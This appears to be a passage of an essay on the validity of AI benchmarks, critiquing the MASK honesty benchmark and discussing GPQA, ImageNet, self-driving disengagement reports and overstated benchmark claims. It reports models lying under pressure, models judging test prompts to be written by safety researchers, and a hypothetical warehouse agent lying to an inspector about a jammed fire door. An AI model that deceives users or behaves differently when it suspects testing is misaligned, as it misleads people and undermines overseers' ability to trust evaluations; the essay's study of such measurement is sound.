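| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of correct beliefs and −0.60 with the honesty score. This is good discriminant evidence, because the honesty score would have risen with compute if it measured knowledge.

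#### When ignorance counts as honesty

The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs both raise it. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of the models tested and so got the highest score, 86.9%. It mostly had no stable belief to contradict or gave no clear answer. Knowledge affects the score again, but in the opposite direction, because a model that knows more has more opportunities to lie.

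Ren and colleagues therefore also report a version of the honesty score that drops items on which the model has no belief. The correlation between honesty and computation stays negative but weakens. Under a stricter rule, which counts an item as a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs, the correlation disappears once they drop those items. The results support the claim that larger models were no more honest, but are only weak evidence that larger models were less honest.

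Random variation can also look like lying. If a small model's answers under pressure were unrelated to its neutral answers, they would contradict them about half the time on yes-or-no propositions, which is close to Llama 3.2 1B's 49%. An evaluator could estimate this effect by adding prompts of the same length and style that give the model no reason to lie, and counting the contradictions on them as noise.

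#### Whether the elicited answer is a belief

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. The definition is clear enough to apply, and larger models pass the consistency checks more often. But calling a contradiction a lie also requires assuming that the model still holds the belief under pressure and wants the reader to accept the false statement.

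Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question both assumptions. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are still secure after a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. The procedure would record a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction, and an author can write a character's lies without lying.

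Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. These answers only suggest that models doubt the prompts during the test itself, because a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks.

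A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. In the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always made Gemini drop its role. A model's answer that differs from its answer to a neutral prompt could therefore be a lie, role-play or a sincere report of a new belief.

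Ren and colleagues anticipated some of this. They left out obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that claim new evidence, and they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. About 67% of those cases were lies, so a model that always said its statement was false would have matched 67% of the labels. The result still suggests that GPT-4o could often detect when it had contradicted itself. Ren and colleagues relied on scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, rather than testing for an intention to mislead.

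#### Lies that MASK doesn't count

Other faults make the score too lenient. In one item, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks about rodents. The model admitted that the staff knew of a minor problem, then invented the reassuring detail that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK recorded no lie, because the item tested only the proposition that the staff knew. Smith and colleagues found many such cases when they had a language model read whole conversations. MASK also misses lies of omission. According to a comment under the post that announced *The MASK Benchmark*, the procedure marks them as evasions, although they too can manipulate what a user believes.

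Smith and colleagues accept that missed lies do less harm when people only compare models. This is true if the procedure misses a similar share of every model's lies. But a model that admits the main fact and lies about the details would look better than one that lies more bluntly.

The judge also makes mistakes. Its final labels agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 items, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

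### Results from 2026

Newer results show that a model's MASK score depends on what counts as its statement. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested its Code World Model with the version of the score that drops missing beliefs and counts evasions as honest. The model scored 44.8% when the judge saw only the final answer and 55.5% when the judge also saw the reasoning, because the reasoning often contained the truth. Both figures may be accurate, but a user who sees only final answers needs the lower one. On the same measure, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 87.3%, with reported uncertainties of about 2 to 3 points.

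Meta then added instructions to reason about conflicts between a request and the truth, and to "always state your true knowledge", and the scores rose by 12 to 13 points. A MASK score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a company that deploys the model with a different prompt can't assume that the published score applies. The rise also suggests that some of the lies came from a tendency to obey whoever wrote the prompt. Whether that tendency is part of dishonesty depends on the definition. An employee who lies on her manager's orders has still lied, but training her to question orders is a different remedy from training her to be more honest.

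A stronger test is to change the model itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of shifting a model's internal activity, while it writes, towards a pattern associated with honesty. They raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. If the pattern represents honesty, the scores respond to the construct, as the causal definition of validity requires. But the same shift might have made the model less willing to play a role. An evaluator could check by giving the steered model harmless acting tasks, such as voicing a villain in a play. If it refused them, the higher score would be weaker evidence of honesty.

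*Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often each won as the impostor in a game where the impostor has to deceive the other players. It found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It also isn't clear that the two should be related, since winning takes skill at deception and MASK is meant to measure the inclination to lie. The paper calls the comparison exploratory and draws no conclusion about MASK from it.

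### What a better name repairs

Renaming a measure is enough when it accurately measures the quantity in its definition and people want to know that quantity. "Variance share of error" describes the Hot Mess score accurately, and a developer can use the score to decide whether averaging several answers would help, without knowing anything about the models' goals. Averaging could remove up to four-fifths of the error for model B, which has a share of 0.80, but at most a quarter for model A.

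Renaming that score would not make it evidence about goals. To get such evidence, an evaluator could give an agent many different tasks and check whether its deviations favour the same outcome. If a purchasing agent overspends on one supplier's paper, software and furniture, a single aim would explain all three. The evaluator could also infer an aim from the first half of a long run and test whether it predicts the agent's behaviour in the second half. An agent that pursues a different wrong goal in each run would then look coherent within runs but not between them, a difference that error-incoherence can't show.

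Honesty needed a new measurement from the start. Relabelling the share of true statements as "truthfulness" stops people from misreading it, but it still doesn't tell users whether a model lies. That can't be calculated from true and false statements alone, because the same false statement can be an honest mistake or a lie. MASK supplies the missing information by separately measuring what the model believes.

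Scale Labs' *MASK* describes the benchmark as designed to measure honesty in language models. A more modest name, such as "contradiction under pressure", would be closer to what the procedure records. The benchmark's treatment of missing beliefs is a fault in the scoring, which the version without items where the model has no belief fixes.

To show that a model lies in real use, evaluators would need better evidence of what it believes when it makes the statement. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, whose actions can conflict with what they say. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse learns that a fire door is jammed, tells an inspector that every exit works, and sends staff a new evacuation plan that avoids the door. The plan shows that the agent still treats the door as jammed, so a change of belief is a poor explanation for what it told the inspector. The agent could still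 be role-playing if it suspects that the warehouse isn't real.

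## Choosing what to claim from a score

Suppose a model answers 340 of 400 multiple-choice science questions correctly. Its developer could claim that the model got 85% on this test, that it can answer graduate-level science questions, or that it reasons well about science. All three claims are based on the same score, but each needs different evidence.

### Kane's validity argument

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for checking claims based on test scores from 1992 onwards. Someone who wants to draw a conclusion from a test first writes down every inference that leads from the answers to the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then looks for evidence for and against each assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the method to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write the argument as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, which means that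 the measurement *M* and the assumptions *A* together imply the conclusion *I*.

If a laboratory wants to use the model to check its plans for experiments, the argument might run as follows:

| Inference | Main assumption | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers to a score of 85% | The answer key and scorer are right | An audit of the key and a test of the scorer |
| From the score to performance on similar questions | The questions are a fair sample, and the model hasn't seen them | An error bar and results on newly written questions |
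| From that performance to scientific reasoning | The questions require reasoning and cover its important parts | Altered questions and comparisons with other tests of reasoning and recall |
| From reasoning to the decision to use the model | Better reasoning leads to better checks, and the remaining mistakes are tolerable | A trial on the laboratory's own plans |

Kane compares these inferences to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span is broken. Suppose the laboratory thinks the four inferences have a 95%, 90%, 50% and 80% chance of holding, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The whole argument then has a 34% chance of holding. Removing all doubt about the answer key would raise this only to 36%, but evidence that raised the third inference's chance from 50% to 80% would raise it to 55%. The laboratory should therefore work on the weakest inference first,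 and claim less if it can't find good evidence for that inference.

### Three claims from one exam

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) choose the evidence for a claim based on whether it is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as the share of a textbook's algebra questions that a model answers correctly. The paper applies this distinction to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry.

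The narrowest claim is that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these. GPQA measures this directly, so the evaluator mainly has to check that the questions cover the three subjects well and that the result holds wherever people will rely on it. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, but the questions may still leave out some topics. The balance between subjects can matter too. Suppose the invented test has 300 physics and chemistry questions and 100 biology questions. If the model scores 85% overall and gets 285 of the physics and chemistry questions right, it got only 55 of the biology questions right, so a biologist would learn little from the overall score.

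A broader claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general, including ones that aren't multiple choice. This ability is a different criterion, so the evaluator needs evidence that GPQA scores predict it. She could test 30 models on both GPQA and real graduate exams and compare the results. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, although that paper did compare models with human experts.

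General reasoning ability is a construct, so an evaluator who claims that GPQA measures it would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't mainly reflect knowledge or memory. The comparison with people who could use Google is some evidence for the second point, because those people could look facts up. But they had limited time, which may have made the questions harder for them in ways unrelated to reasoning.

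Some claims depend on more than one construct. Someone who expects a model to diagnose patients well because it scored high on GPQA assumes that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medicine, and that good medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. No established theory explains how such abilities are related in AI systems. A hospital can avoid these three assumptions by testing the model on diagnoses.

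The line between criteria and constructs is less sharp than it looks. Even a criterion that sounds directly measurable, such as "the share of scientific questions answered correctly", requires someone to decide which questions are scientific and which answers are correct. Salaudeen and colleagues recognise that a criterion may be easy to measure only because someone has already made these decisions.

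### Claims about rankings and limits

Scores may support a claim that one model is better than another without supporting a claim about how good either one is. In the ImageNet benchmark, models classify photographs into 1,000 categories. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine whether this drop shows progress in classifying images generally.

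Models did about 11% to 14% worse when researchers recreated the ImageNet test with new photographs, so the original error rates don't carry over even to very similar pictures. The scoring is also generous. A model gets five guesses, so it can guess "tiger" and "shovel" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and still get full marks if another guess is right. But the ranking of the models hardly changed on the new photographs, as Hardt pointed out about such recreated tests, and it was similar on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can show which models are better at classifying images, and that this is enough to track engineering progress. ImageNet scores are weaker evidence of how much better those models are, because the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture.

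Low scores also need careful interpretation. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to the Fragile Families Challenge, which asked them to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This isn't enough to conclude that nobody can predict grades, because the survey may have included too few families or missed something important. An evaluator who finds that every current model fails a task also has to rule out a faulty test harness before concluding that AI systems can't do it.

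### Four responses to a failed check

When a check fails, the evaluator can correct the error, narrow the name, restrict the use or build a new measure.

| What the check shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The test measures the right quantity with an error whose size can be estimated | Correct the error |
| The test measures a narrower quantity that people still want to know | Narrow the name |
| The scores can be trusted only for some systems or purposes | Restrict the use |
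| The scores don't contain the information that users need | Build a new measure |

If 12 answers in the science test's key are wrong, the evaluator can correct them and should then rescore every model, including those whose developers haven't complained.

If a model's share of correct answers falls from 85% to 60% when a researcher removes the answer options, she could call the original score "multiple-choice science questions answered correctly". Hägele and colleagues similarly narrowed a name when they changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence". A narrower name helps only if people stop making the broader claim. The problem remains if a developer uses the narrower name in its technical report but "scientific reasoning" in its advertisements.

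If some developers train their models on thousands of questions similar to those on the test and others don't, the evaluator can stop comparing models from different developers. She can still compare two versions of one model that had the same amount of this training.

None of these responses would show whether the model can find flaws in the laboratory's plans. For that, the laboratory needs a new measure. It could put known flaws into 200 old plans, then count how many flaws the model finds and how often it objects to something that is fine. The new test has to pass the same checks as the old one, and its scores can't be compared with earlier results, so it is worth building only when the easier responses don't answer the user's question.

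### Data collected for another purpose

It is often right to restrict the use of data collected for a different purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people misread records kept for monitoring or regulation as comparisons between AI systems. Their main example is self-driving cars. Companies that tested these cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and disengagements, which are times when a car leaves self-driving mode, for instance because the safety driver takes over. The state doesn't present these reports as a comparison of companies, but it is tempting to use them as a ranking.

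An invented example shows how such a ranking can go wrong even if every report is correct:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Motorway disengagements | 90 | 5 |
| City miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| City disengagements | 100 | 450 |
| Disengagements per million miles | 190 | 455 |

Company B's overall rate is more than twice A's, although its rate is half of A's both on motorways and in cities. B looks worse because it does most of its testing in cities. Comparing the companies separately on each kind of road removes this problem, but B's drivers might also take over sooner than A's, and the reports wouldn't show that.

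American regulators also collect crash reports, which are useful for spotting dangerous faults. But the reports don't include the miles driven, and several can describe the same crash. A company with more cars on the road can have more crashes even if its cars are safer. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver compared their crash rates with estimates for human drivers. Its conclusion depends on whether those estimates come from similar roads and conditions. Waymo's involvement is another reason to want an independent replication, though the study needed the company's mileage data.

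Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data, specifying the capability, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how people record events, and who has access to the data. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it works across different kinds of AI system. But asking about opportunities for failure is a useful addition to Kane's method. A chatbot with 10 million users will probably produce more complaints than one with 10,000, so a count of complaints alone can't show which is safer.

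### Whether prediction is enough

Some testing experts think a score can be useful without measuring any construct. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt a version of this view from Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If scores on olympiad mathematics problems reliably predict how well models answer university algebra questions, people may use them for that purpose even if they disagree about what the scores measure. Hathcoat cites Kane's similar remark that one can find out whether a person can do a job without understanding how she does it.

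Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' messages. Across many models, scores on the science test correlate 0.8 with the share of customers' problems solved, and that share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model one standard deviation above average on the test should solve about 8 percentage points more of the problems than the average model. The company can use the scores to draw up a shortlist without deciding whether the test measures reasoning.

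Whoever is choosing among the shortlisted models should still try them on real messages. Among models with the same test score, the share of problems solved would have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If a model solves 70% of the problems, a trial on 400 messages would estimate its share with a standard error of only about 2.3 percentage points.

A test can predict something without measuring it. Scores on the recall test, for example, rose with reasoning ability but didn't depend on it. The difference matters when someone acts on the scores. If a developer trains a model on thousands of science questions, its test score may rise by 10 points without the model helping any more customers.

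Checking a prediction requires an outcome to compare it with, and that outcome can be a bad measure too. Hathcoat illustrates this with apples sorted by colour to separate good from bad. Nobody can tell whether the sorting worked without another way to recognise a good apple. Likewise, the company may count a problem as solved whenever a customer stops writing, although some customers have simply given up. Anyone checking the science test's predictions against the company's records then has to ask what those records measure.

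Showing that a score predicts the outcome users care about is enough when they can observe that outcome and the new systems resemble those already checked. The company should keep checking, since training may change the relationship between the score and the outcome. To claim that a model is honest when nobody can check its statements, the evaluator has to explain why honest models would score higher, because there is no outcome to compare with the score.

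### Whether weak evidence makes benchmarks useless

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. It relies on a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that nearly half of the articles reviewed offered no such evidence. One could go further and dismiss most benchmarks.

This is a strong objection to the claims that attract the most attention. If a developer cites a benchmark score only to show that its model can reason, the score can't serve that purpose without evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. Branford and Kraft also point out that well-funded companies have a reason to overstate what high scores mean, because the scores bring them prestige and customers. They quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little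 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That would undermine even the narrowest claim, because no single model would have achieved all the published scores.

But a lack of evidence that a benchmark measures its construct doesn't show that it fails to, and many uses don't depend on the construct. If a model's score on the 400 science questions drops from 85% to 71% after a software update, its developer has good reason to look for a fault, whatever the questions measure. A researcher can read the wrong answers to find out which topics need work. If a model solves a hard problem it can't have seen before, that shows it can solve that problem. These uses still require a correct answer key and a reliable scorer.

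In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues write that the vast majority of the benchmarks they reviewed fell short in at least one of five areas, but they are optimistic that benchmark makers can fix the problem. Until then, it makes more sense to reject the unsupported claims than to discard the scores.

### Writing down the result

A developer could report the result of the science test like this:

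> In September 2026, Model M answered 340 of 400 four-option science questions correctly, or 85% (95% interval: 81% to 89%). It had one attempt at each question and no tools. It scored 95% in physics and chemistry and 55% in biology. The evaluators corrected 12 errors in the answer key before scoring. The result applies to multiple-choice questions of this kind. The evaluators did not test whether the model had seen the questions in training, whether it does as well without answer options, or whether its score predicts performance in research. The score alone is not evidence of general scientific reasoning.

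The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from untested assumptions. For example, it would be just as narrow if the model had memorised 40 answers.

Readers can reasonably make different decisions based on the same statement. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that people decide in advance how much risk they will accept and demand stronger evidence when mistakes could do more harm. A website that needs physics practice questions might try having Model M write them and a teacher check them. A laboratory that wants a model to check biology experiments would have good reason to run its own trial of Model M before using it.
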